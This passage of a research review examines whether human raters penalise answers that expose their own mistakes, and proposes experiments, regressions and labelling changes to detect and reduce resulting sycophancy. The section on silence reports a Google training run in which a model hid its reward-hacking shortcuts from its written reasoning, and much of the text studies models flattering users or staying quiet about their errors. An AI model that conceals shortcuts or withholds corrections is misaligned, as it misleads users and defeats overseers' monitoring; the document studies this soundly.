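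The result suggests that preference labels could lead to sycophancy even if raters' pride plays no part. Raters who enjoy a warm tone would choose warmer answers, including on questions where nobody has made a mistake. Training on those choices would make the model warmer, and as a side effect it could start agreeing with false beliefs. A developer who found the model endorsing errors might wrongly conclude that raters had marked down answers that corrected users.

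### Behaviours that need no threatened rater

All the behaviours measured in these studies would look the same if no rater had felt threatened, including deference to claims in the prompt, giving way to objections, GPT‑4o's flattery, persuasive wrong answers, worse answers for less educated users and the warm models' errors. Raters' discomfort may still have made some of these behaviours worse, but the behaviours themselves are not evidence that it did.

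The wording of a sycophantic answer may not reveal its cause either. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, instructed a model to agree with people out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and tested it in 948 situations. An AI judge that read only the answers identified the instruction 57.8% of the time. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity separated the three instructions perfectly.

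The instructions may have made the internal differences easy to find, but the researchers could still separate the three types with 96.7% accuracy when the situation, rather than an instruction, suggested each type. So different processes inside a model can produce similar agreement. But a model that agrees to avoid conflict may not have learned to do so from raters who felt hurt. Its internal activity could show how it produces an answer, but not what the raters felt when they chose between answers.

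### Silence as a response to a penalty

A penalty on answers that expose a user's shortcomings should, above all, encourage models to stay silent about the user's mistakes. The studies of trained models above did not measure this silence. A result from Google shows how a penalty can produce silence in a different setting.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. They may also take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, known as reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which training pressure affected the written reasoning as well as the answer. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%.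 The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it discussed openly fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the pressure no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused it to mention them less.

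Raters who marked down any mention of their mistakes might have a similar effect. The model could continue to detect that a user was wrong about whether glass flows, but stop pointing it out. It would still answer correctly when asked directly, so a test of its knowledge would not reveal the problem.

The comparison is loose, however. Google's model left its own misconduct out of reasoning that users might never read, whereas a chatbot that ignores a user's mistake withholds information from that user. The pressure in Google's run may also have been far stronger and more consistent than a slight bias in human labels. A chatbot could also learn to ignore mistakes by training on example answers whose writers thought it rude to correct a stranger who had only asked about windows.

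## Experiments that could detect the bias

A trained model's behaviour cannot show what its raters felt, so a test of whether wounded pride biases ratings has to study the raters themselves. The key test would compare how raters judge an answer that exposes their own mistake with how other raters judge the same answer when it exposes someone else's. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison.

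Naveed and Fain measured how people rated an assistant that disagreed with them, but their participants did not choose between answers or judge corrections of other people's errors. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to choose between assistants, but the conversations contained few factual mistakes to expose. Tests of models don't measure how people react. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none explicitly measured how people perceive it.

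### The core experiment

The experiment needs people who have made a mistake and two accurate answers, only one of which points the mistake out.

A rater first answers a factual question and says how sure they are. Suppose they are 80% sure that the glass in medieval windows has flowed downwards. They then read a short explanation, with sources, of why it hasn't, and state their confidence again. Raters who get the question right skip to the next question.

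Next, the rater sees a prompt that repeats the mistaken theory and asks why old panes are thicker at the bottom. A program randomly attributes the theory in the prompt to the rater or to another participant. Two answers follow, and both correctly explain the thickness by uneven sheets. The exposing answer adds that the participant was wrong to think the glass had flowed. The other answer adds that glaziers cut many panes from large spun discs. The rater picks the better answer.

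Researchers can match the two answers for length and ask other people to check that they are equally accurate and polite. The match will never be perfect, since a remark about the mistake may be more useful than a fact about discs. But both groups of raters see the same pair, so any such advantage should help the exposing answer about equally in each group. The experiment therefore measures the own-error gap, which is how much less often the exposing answer wins when the mistake is the rater's own.

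Feelings about the other participant could distort this gap. Raters who want to spare a stranger's feelings would mark down the answer that exposes the mistake in both groups, which would make the gap too small. Raters who enjoy seeing a stranger corrected would make it too large. A third group could judge the same pair after learning that a computer program generated the mistake, which would remove both motives.

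The same method works for ignorance. Raters who reply "I don't know" would choose between an answer that mentions their lack of knowledge and one that doesn't.

### Keeping beliefs the same

Every rater in the comparison made the same mistake before the program assigned a name to it, so the two groups hold the same beliefs on average. Disbelief should therefore reduce wins for the answer that exposes the mistake by about the same amount in both groups.

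Researchers don't have to deceive anyone, because they can use a mistake that another participant really made. But a rater who learns that somebody else shared their theory may become more confident in it. Researchers can keep this from affecting only one group by telling everyone that several participants gave the same answer.

An earlier experiment shows a problem with deceiving participants. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had 237 people solve logic problems and write an argument for each solution. The researchers later showed each participant one of their own answers and arguments as if it were somebody else's, and told them they had originally chosen a different answer. Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed the switch. Participants whose original answer was right were more likely to notice than those whose answer was wrong (64% compared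 with 41%), so those who didn't notice were not representative of the whole group.

Among the participants who didn't notice, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones, which suggests that people are better at finding flaws in reasoning when they think it is someone else's. This could create an own-error gap without any hurt feelings, because raters might not see what was wrong with their own theory. The explanation that raters read before choosing is meant to prevent this. If both groups are equally sure afterwards that glass doesn't flow, they no longer disagree about the facts.

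The explanation may also make the exposing answer hurt less than it would in ordinary labelling, because raters have just learned that they were wrong. Researchers could therefore skip the explanation for half of the raters. Those raters would still start with the same beliefs in both groups, but some might refuse to believe a correction because it embarrassed them.

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) describes a way to detect that kind of refusal. About 1,000 participants answered numerical questions with guesses they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess, and judged whether its source always told the truth or always lied. Because participants thought the two messages were equally likely to be true, neither gave them a reason to trust the source more.

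Yet participants thought messages favouring their political party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages against it. When the question was how well they had done in the experiment compared with other people, they also trusted good news more than bad.

This method could be adapted for preference labels. A rater would take a quiz and guess how many of 100 other people they had beaten, again choosing a number equally likely to be too high or too low. They would then choose between two machine answers, one saying they had done better than their guess and the other saying they had done worse. Raters who care only about accuracy should choose each answer about half the time. If raters favoured the flattering answer about themselves but not about a stranger whose score they had guessed in the same way, disbelief could not explain the difference. But raters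 might choose good news because they enjoy it rather than because bad news hurts, and one of the two answers has to be false. The method therefore works best alongside the core experiment.

### The regression

A logistic regression can estimate the own-error gap from the labels:

log-odds(left answer wins) = β₀ + β₁E + β₂Own + β₃(E × Own)

E is 1 if the left answer exposes the mistake and −1 if the right answer does. Own is 1 if the rater made the mistake and 0 if another participant did.

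The coefficient β₀ measures any tendency to choose the answer on the left. β₁ measures the overall advantage or disadvantage of the answer that exposes the mistake when the mistake is someone else's, including the effects of usefulness, tone and disbelief. β₂ should be close to zero, because a rater's own mistake gives them no reason to prefer one side of the screen.

The key result is β₃, the interaction between own error and exposure. If the answer that exposes a mistake wins 50% of the time when the mistake is someone else's and 45% when it is the rater's own, β₁ is 0 and β₃ is −0.20, the same as the 0.2-point reward penalty in the earlier invented examples.

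Giving each question its own β₁ stops a few badly matched pairs from distorting the estimate. Researchers should also account for similarity between labels from the same rater when they calculate the margin of error, as Thaler did for repeated judgments.

A negative β₃ would show that raters penalise exposure of their own mistakes, but not that they feel hurt, so researchers would also have to measure self-threat. They could adapt the statements that Harari and Amir used. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) used a three-item scale of threat to self-worth, and people answered the items very consistently (a reliability of 0.91 out of 1). Raters should fill in such a scale after choosing, because seeing the questions earlier could reveal the purpose of the study.

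### How many labels the experiment needs

The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of independent labels that each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the exposing answer's win rates in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a win rate of 55% or 45% from one of 50% takes about 1,560 labels per group.

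Labels from one rater are not independent, because some people like corrections more than others do. The standard adjustment multiplies n by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same rater. With 20 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so each group needs about 3,040 labels from 152 raters. At a correlation of 0.2, each group would need about 7,500 labels.

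| Exposing answer's win rate (other's mistake, own mistake) | Labels per group if independent | Labels per group with 20 per rater and a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40% | 380 | 750 |
| 50%, 45% | 1,560 | 3,040 |
| 50%, 48% | 9,800 | 19,100 |

The last row may be the most realistic. Even the strongest preference in Anthropic's labels had an effect of only about 6 percentage points, and the effect of discomfort with superior machine competence could easily be smaller.

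Careless labeling further increases the number of labels needed. If raters chose at random a fifth of the time, a gap of 5 points would shrink to 4, and the experiment would need about 2,440 labels instead of 1,560. Researchers shouldn't solve this by discarding weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where a participant had called one answer much better, because people's slight preferences were so inconsistent. That is reasonable for testing models, but a small penalty for exposure is most likely to change the choice when two answers are close.

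Each rater also has to make 20 mistakes. Someone who gets 60% of questions right would need to answer about 50, so researchers should choose questions that many people get wrong.

A cheaper design would have every rater judge corrections of both their own and other people's mistakes. Each rater's general liking for corrections would then cancel out, and about 1,560 labels of each kind could be enough. But raters could more easily guess the experiment's purpose.

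### Separating the explanations

If the core experiment found an own-error gap, researchers could change one thing at a time to find the cause.

A self-affirmation exercise would test most directly whether self-threat causes the gap. Some raters would spend a few minutes writing about a value that matters to them, which psychologists use to make a blow to self-worth easier to bear, while others would write about something neutral. If the gap comes from hurt pride, it should be smaller among raters who wrote about their values. The exercise may also make people more open to unwelcome facts, so researchers should use it in the version of the experiment where raters have already accepted the explanation.

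Experiments can test whether raters are protecting their self-image or their reputation by varying whether others see their choices. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, data annotators switched to an AI's recommendation 30.5% of the time when the person evaluating them saw only their accuracy. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, the rate fell to 26.2% and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The effect doesn't require a financial incentive. With no money at stake, Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, told half of 220 participants that a researcher would discuss their use of AI in a short video call, and those participants used the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less.

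In the core experiment, some raters would label anonymously, while others would expect a reviewer to see both their original mistake and their choice. A bias that appeared only among raters who expected a reviewer would suggest concern for reputation, whereas one that also appeared among anonymous raters would fit hurt pride better. Expecting a reviewer could also reduce the bias, because raters may want to show that they can take a correction.

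Researchers could also tell raters that human experts, rather than a machine, wrote both answers. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), participants who compared a human text with an AI text favoured the one labelled "Human Generated", even when the researchers had swapped the labels. Because labels can influence choices in this way, both answers need the same label, so that a general preference for human writing cancels out. If the gap is larger when raters believe a machine wrote the answers, they probably mind being outdone by a machine in particular. If it is just as large when they believe human experts did, they dislike having their mistakes exposed by anyone, which would still bias preference data for AI training.

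Varying the machine's stated accuracy separates disbelief from self-threat, but only among raters who haven't read the explanation. Experimenters would tell some of these raters that the machine is right 70% of the time on such questions, and tell others 90%. By the two-option calculation, someone who is 80% sure that glass flows should keep that belief in the first case and abandon it in the second. By reducing disbelief, higher stated accuracy should therefore make raters more likely to prefer the exposing answer. It should leave self-threat unchanged or increase it, because people find it harder to dismiss a correction from a reliable source.

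Changing how competent raters think a machine is may take a strong manipulation. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) varied whether an AI's accuracy was high or low. Participants in the low-accuracy group were more inclined to think their own judgments were better than the AI's, but only by 0.29 standard deviations. Researchers should therefore ask raters how accurate they think the machine is, rather than assume they believed what they read.

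Researchers need to test tone separately, because people may mind a blunt remark more when it is about them. They could write a gentle and a blunt version of each answer that exposes the rater's lesser competence, then check whether the preference gap persists with the gentle version.

| Explanation | Own-error gap in the core experiment | After self-affirmation | In private | With a machine rather than a human source | With higher stated accuracy |
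|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurt pride at any correction | Yes | Smaller | Remains | Similar | Same or larger |
| Discomfort at being outdone by a machine | Yes | Smaller | Remains | Larger | Same or larger |
| Disbelief or deference | No | No gap | No gap | No gap | No gap, but the exposing answer wins more often in both groups |
| Dislike of a blunt tone | Only if the correction is blunt | Little change | Remains | Little change | Little change |
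| Concern for reputation | Mainly under observation | Little change | Disappears | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| General dislike of machines | No | No gap | No gap | No gap | No gap |

Each of these predictions is based on one explanation alone, but several explanations may be true at once. For example, a rater could both doubt a correction and resent it.

The follow-up tests also need far more data than the core experiment. To show that self-affirmation removes a gap of 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 3,130 independent labels in each of four groups (own or other's mistake, with or without self-affirmation). If self-affirmation only halved the gap, they would need about 12,500 in each. It makes sense to establish that a gap exists before paying for these tests.

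### When the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers

Shapira and colleagues propose a simpler comparison, between author-coupled labelling and labelling by independent raters. They conjecture that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic reward models and trained models.

Shapira and colleagues' reasoning concerns beliefs rather than pride. They suggest that raters may favour an answer that agrees with a user's mistake either because it seems supportive or because the raters share the mistake, which the researchers call self-agreement. Someone who writes a false belief into a prompt usually holds it, while an independent rater may not, so self-agreement should be most common when people judge answers to their own prompts.

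As an invented example, suppose raters who believe the false theory that glass flows choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and other raters choose it 20% of the time. People who wrote the theory into their prompts would choose that answer 80% of the time. If 30% of independent raters believe the theory, they would choose it 38% of the time as a group. Training would favour the false answer if it used the prompt writers' labels, and the true answer if it used the independent raters' labels. The conjecture would be correct in this example even though nobody feels hurt.

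To look for hurt pride, researchers would have to compare prompt writers with independent raters who hold the same false belief equally strongly. A preference for answers that match their own beliefs should affect both groups equally. If the prompt writers still chose the answer that agreed with them more often, pride would be one possible reason. But they also know better what they wanted from the answer, and they may know things about the conversation that the independent raters don't.

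*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives an example of this last problem. A participant preferred an answer that ended with questions about a film. Three independent raters preferred the other answer after seeing comments that the questions seemed out of place. The raters had not seen the earlier conversation, in which the film might have come up, so their disagreement with the participant doesn't show that anyone was wrong. A fair comparison would use standalone questions or show everyone the whole conversation.

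A negative result would not rule out hurt pride either. People who ask a question may want the true answer more than a stranger would, and this could hide any reluctance to see their own mistakes exposed.

### Looking for the bias in existing labels

A developer can start with labels it already has. An AI model could cheaply mark which answers reveal a user's mistake, a feature that the analysis of Anthropic's 15,000 comparisons did not include. People could then check a sample of the model's decisions.

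The developer could then compare prompts in which users state a false belief as their own with prompts in which they attribute one to somebody else, such as "my brother says that glass flows". If corrections win less often in the first kind of prompt, wounded pride is a possible cause. But users weren't assigned to these prompts at random, and those who quote somebody else's belief may already doubt it and hope to hear that it is wrong.

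There may also be too few suitable pairs. If one comparison in 20 paired an answer that corrects a user's mistake with one that doesn't, 15,000 comparisons would provide 750 such pairs, less than half of what a single group in the core experiment needs. Large AI companies have far more labels than this, so they are in the best position to run this audit.

### Asking the same rater twice

Asking annotators the same question more than once can show which labels reflect a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, two public collections of human judgments. On different occasions, one PRISM annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same exchange, in which a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help.

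The researchers examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given scores at least 15 points apart to identical content. They concluded that in 25 the annotator probably had no real preference, and that in 14 the annotator had formed one on the spot. In PluriHarms, when annotators rated the harm of two prompts with the same meaning, their scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

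Less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful, so their inconsistency was not just random noise. Removing the least consistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

A similar check could help with corrections. If a rater rejects a correction in one wording and accepts it in another, the wording probably matters more than having a mistake exposed. It might also help to have raters judge the same answers again a few days later, when any embarrassment may have faded. If answers that expose a rater's mistake get higher ratings the second time, that would be weak evidence of hurt pride, because the rater might also have looked up the facts in the meantime.

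But consistency checks cannot detect a bias that raters apply consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point about people who each interpret a word such as "helpful" in their own way but do so consistently. Someone who marks down every answer that exposes their mistakes would also appear reliable. A developer who kept only the most consistent raters could even strengthen the bias.

### Auditing the rater's state of mind

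Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for a related problem. They suspect that raters under prolonged stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fifth of labels came from stressed raters, and stress shifted their choices by 15 percentage points, the overall preference would shift by 3 points. Testing the reward model on other labels from the same raters wouldn't reveal the shift, because those labels would contain the same bias.

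Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing material. Only companies with records of who labelled what, and when, can test this. They could also use these records to help detect wounded pride, by checking whether raters become harsher towards corrections just after an answer has exposed one of their own mistakes. If the order of tasks is random, differences between tasks could not easily explain such a change.

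Outsiders can audit only the trained models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit using 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral factual questions and borderline safety cases. They would collect at least five responses to each prompt and measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings. They plan to test this on three versions of Tülu 3, saved after successive stages of training.

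The pilot would test only whether these measurements are reliable. It couldn't show whether raters' stress had any effect, because GPT‑4o, not human raters, judged the new comparisons for Tülu 3's preference training. The audit also concerns distress, not self-threat. To adapt it to self-threat, researchers could give a model the same false claim twice, once as the user's own view and once as a friend's, and count how often the model points out the error.

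### Training small models on each group's labels

The core experiment would show whether raters penalise answers that expose their mistakes, but not whether a model learns to avoid such answers. To find out, researchers could train one small reward model on labels from raters who judged corrections of their own mistakes, and another on labels from raters who judged corrections of someone else's. They would first rewrite the prompts to have the same wording in both sets. Apart from chance variation in training, any difference between the models would then come from the raters' choices.

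Both reward models would score new pairs of answers about unfamiliar topics. If the exposing answer won 45% of the time in one group and 50% in the other, its score lead over the alternative should be about 0.2 lower in the model trained on the first group. A smaller difference would suggest that the model had failed to learn what the exposing answers had in common. Researchers could estimate how much of the difference might be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the labels between the two groups and training new models.

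Researchers could then use each reward model to train a small chatbot and test how it responds to users' mistakes. One suitable test, which Naveed and Fain ran on their assistants, compares a model's feedback on the same piece of work when the user claims to have written it and when the user says someone else did. They should also count how often the chatbot answers correctly but doesn't mention the user's mistake.

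A few thousand labels may be too few to visibly change a chatbot, so a null result would not show that the bias is harmless at the scale of commercial training. A positive result would be more informative because raters would be randomly assigned, so the chatbot's silence could be traced to whose mistakes they had seen exposed.

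## Changing how labels are collected

Developers could change how they collect labels without waiting for these experiments. The right change depends on why raters reject corrections, because a change that helps when raters don't believe a correction may not help when the correction hurts their pride, and may even hurt it more.

Better labels also can't fix faults that labels didn't cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three families of open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, GPT‑4o judged the new preference comparisons for one family, Tülu 3, so the results are weaker evidence about labels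 from people.

### Asking somebody else

The most direct way to keep hurt pride from biasing the labels is to have someone other than the prompt writer judge the answers. That removes the personal stake, unless the rater privately held the same mistaken belief as the prompt writer.

Independent raters may still disbelieve the correction, and taking a majority vote among more of them can make the false answer more likely to win. Suppose 60% of raters think that glass flows and choose accordingly. A single rater will pick the false answer 60% of the time, a majority of three raters 65% of the time, and a majority of 25 raters 85% of the time.

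*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It compared three collections of human preferences, using an AI grader to score how far each answer validated or challenged the user's claims. The table shows how often people preferred the more validating answer minus how often they preferred the less validating one, in percentage points.

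| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Arena's visitors usually judge answers to their own questions, so the 23.4-point gap there fits the idea that people resist criticism when they have a personal stake. But HH-RLHF's crowd workers had to judge as if they had written the requests, and their gap for invalid claims was small. The collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions. Community Alignment, for example, recruited people in five countries to study diverse values. Any of these differences could explain the gaps.

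Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that responses that agree with the user aren't preferred mainly in cases where the user needs correcting. A developer could do both without knowing why people preferred agreement.

Independent raters know less about what the prompt writer wanted. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people said they had expressed in their posts with the emotions other readers saw in those posts. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A stranger should find it easier to judge an explanation of window glass than a reply to somebody grieving, so independent raters seem best suited to factual questions.

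### Giving raters the facts

Developers can reduce disbelief by showing raters a reference answer or fact-check results. If a rater is 80% sure that glass flows and then reads a contrary reference they think is 95% reliable, their confidence should fall to 17%. References should also reduce deference, because raters can use them to catch persuasive but wrong answers.

References don't remove self-threat. They make a correction harder to dismiss, but they also reveal the rater's mistake before the rater reads answer A. No experiment seems to have tested which effect is larger.

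People must write and check the reference answers, and many requests for advice have no agreed answer. A wrong reference could do more harm than having no reference, since raters may defer to it, much as the Greek teachers let an unfairly harsh grade stand. In mathematics, a developer can avoid the problem by using a program to check the answers.

Specialists can often judge an answer without a reference, so they should reject fewer accurate corrections out of ignorance. But each correction may hurt them more, and they may give a machine's opinion too little weight, like the tutors who judged praise.

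Experts are also expensive. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, so 3,000 labels at ten minutes per comparison would cost $200,000. A developer might get most of the benefit by choosing people who know enough to check an answer but haven't built a career on the topic. For the window question, a materials scientist may be a better choice than a museum guide who has told the story about flowing glass for years.

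### Changing what raters are asked to judge

Raters might also give better labels if they had a clearer idea of what to judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of influencing how people express preferences. Participants learned a simple game in which a delivery van loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The participants then compared pairs of short routes.

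The researchers tried to make people follow one of two rules. The score rule favours the path that has earned more points so far. The decision rule favours the path with the better choices, even if those choices haven't raised the score yet. Some participants saw the relevant numbers beside each path, some were trained in the rule, and some only answered a reworded question. That question asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making, instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule.

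| Intervention | Score rule, without and with it | Decision rule, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then judging a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the numbers and training them both worked well in the original game. Rewording the question took almost no effort but significantly helped only with the score rule. In a version of the game that involved chance, one reworded question moved people towards a rule it wasn't meant to promote. Training for the decision rule didn't carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since participants reported more difficulty concentrating. The training and rewording groups had only nine or ten people each.

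Participants who were trained to use the score rule followed it about three-quarters of the time, although they rated their agreement with it at only 4.2 out of 7. People can therefore apply a standard they don't fully agree with. A developer would need raters to do this when they dislike a correction but have been instructed to reward it.

Nobody's pride was at stake in a game about delivery vans, however, and chatbot answers don't come with a correct score to display. The closest equivalent for the window question would be to ask raters which answer would leave a reader with more accurate beliefs, instead of which one they prefer. This should help with hurt feelings and a taste for warmth, since both affect raters' preferences more than their judgments of accuracy. It wouldn't help with disbelief, because a rater who is sure that glass flows will sincerely say that answer B is more accurate.

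### Giving suspect labels less weight

A developer can instead accept biased labels and learn less from them. The Bradley-Terry formula can include a rationality parameter, b, which describes how reliably people choose the answer with the higher score:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(b × (r(A) − r(B)))

Developers usually give every label the same b. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose to set it separately for each label:

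b = σ(k × (θ − D))

An AI judge reads the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability, D, that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The developer picks θ, the value of D at which b falls to one half, and k, which controls how sharply b falls as D rises. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a b of 0.95, and a choice with a D of 0.8 gets a b of 0.05. When both answers have the same score, the second choice moves the scores only a twentieth as much as the first.

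Horter and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions that often lead people into known errors, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model that had not trained on these labels answered 42.4% of the questions correctly. Ordinary training on the labels reduced accuracy to about 2%, while training with the adjusted b raised it to 67.6%.

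The method depends on how well the judge can spot the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge spotted more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with ordinary training. For the four that it spotted less than 55% of the time, accuracy barely changed.

Wounded pride would probably be among the difficult cases. The biased answer was always wrong in these tests, but a rater may have good reasons to choose an answer that doesn't mention their mistake. The judge can't see how the rater felt, so it might treat all such choices as suspect. Suppose again that answers exposing the rater's mistake win 45 of 100 comparisons against otherwise equal answers. If the 55 choices against them got a b of 0.82 and the rest a b of 1, the penalty would disappear. A b of 0.5 for those 55 would overcorrect, leaving the exposing answers 0.61 ahead, as if they had won 65% of the time.

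Horter and colleagues also acknowledge the moral objection that a developer who lets an AI decide which preferences people really hold risks paternalism. Overriding a stated preference seems easier to defend when it reflects an error in probability than when it reflects a wish not to be lectured.

### AI raters

An AI rater costs far less than a person and presumably has no self-esteem to protect. But it was trained on human writing, and often on human preferences, so it may copy how people behave when their pride is hurt.

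AI raters copy some human prejudices. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people and 13 models to choose between passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT‑4's versions of them. People chose GPT‑4's version 13.7 percentage points more often when the human and AI labels were swapped than when they were correct. For the models, the difference was 34.3 points. Without labels, the models chose Queneau's and GPT‑4's passages about equally often.

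AI raters can favour work that is labelled as their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story ideas from 1 to 7. The models gave an average of about 4.9 to sets labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 to sets labelled as another language model's, regardless of who had actually chosen them. When the researchers removed the labels and accounted for quality, they found no overall preference for a model's own work.

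Other tests have given inconsistent results. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms with 27 tasks. Every model rated human experts as more trustworthy, by an average of 5 to 31 points out of 100. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, with one predictor right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and asked them to bet on the next prediction. The models now tended to favour the algorithm, and in 35 of 48 combinations of model and task they were significantly more likely to bet on the better predictor when it was the algorithm than when it was the expert.

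Bo and colleagues collected these results in mid-2024. When they repeated the tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT‑5, the average gap in trust was close to zero. The models' bets were also more accurate and favoured algorithms only slightly. A developer would therefore have to test each new AI rater's choices as well as its stated opinions.

Hiding the source of the answers deals with most of this, because an AI rater's prejudice against machines, like a person's, cancels out when both answers come from machines. A dislike of corrections would not cancel out, and an AI rater could acquire one from its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small model with grading criteria that either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising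 them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. The effect is modest, and the researchers chose the values to produce it, but it shows how a penalty on correction could arise without any rater taking offence.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models endorsed a user's counterargument more often when it came as a follow-up message than when they saw both positions side by side. Developers should therefore have an AI rater compare the answers side by side, outside the conversation. A reliable reference may also help an AI rater more than it would help a proud person. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when an apparently reliable source contradicted the user's stated belief, models sided with the source more often than with the user.

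### Correcting people who were right

If developers reward corrections too freely, models will learn to correct people who have made no mistake. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) studied methods for catching false presuppositions, which are false claims built into a question, such as the one in the window question. Across several models and four sets of questions, the methods that caught more false presuppositions generally also disputed more true ones.

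Weak fact-checking caused much of the problem. With web search, Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly classified 96% of the false presuppositions in a set of questions about cancer, but only 31% of the true ones. For simpler facts about people and things, the figures were 94% and 76%.

These rates matter because most questions people ask are sound. Wang and colleagues read 100 real questions to chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13. If each question took one thing for granted, a checker with the cancer figures would catch 12 of the 13 mistakes and wrongly dispute 60 of the 87 true claims. Even with the better figures, it would wrongly dispute 21. When the researchers weighted their results by how common false presuppositions are, asking the model just to answer the question worked best. Newer models may check facts more reliably, but they would need to be very accurate on true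 claims before routine checking was worthwhile.

Teaching raters to distrust agreement carries the same danger, because it would lose a useful signal. In the Meta comparison, raters on Arena and HH-RLHF preferred more validating answers by about 14 points when the user's factual claim was valid. Shapira and colleagues therefore have good reason to penalise agreement only with false beliefs. Any training in rewarding corrections should include many prompts in which the user is right, and raters should mark down answers that dispute a correct claim.

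### Correcting people tactfully

Tactful wording could reduce both hurt pride and the dislike of bluntness, with little downside if the answer still corrects the mistake. *BrokenMath* (2025), which tests whether models will try to prove false theorems, similarly favors telling the user about the error over quietly repairing the theorem, though it doesn't count quiet repair as sycophancy.

A tactful answer to the window question could add that many people make the same mistake because of the way old panes look. This gives the reader a respectable reason for the mistake and makes the mistake weaker evidence that they are less capable than others.

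Nobody has shown that such wording removes any penalty raters give an answer for exposing their mistakes. In the research on personal disputes, accounting for style didn't remove people's preference for affirmation. If raters are hurt by being wrong rather than by how the answer tells them, some of the penalty will remain whatever the wording. Training models to be warm in general is also risky, since the warm models in the earlier experiment made more factual errors.

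Developers can at least include tactful corrections among the answers that raters compare. If every comparison pairs a blunt correction with a pleasant answer that avoids the subject, a model can't learn from the labels that a correction can be pleasant too. Adding a gentle but explicit correction would also show whether raters object to the correction itself or to how it is worded.

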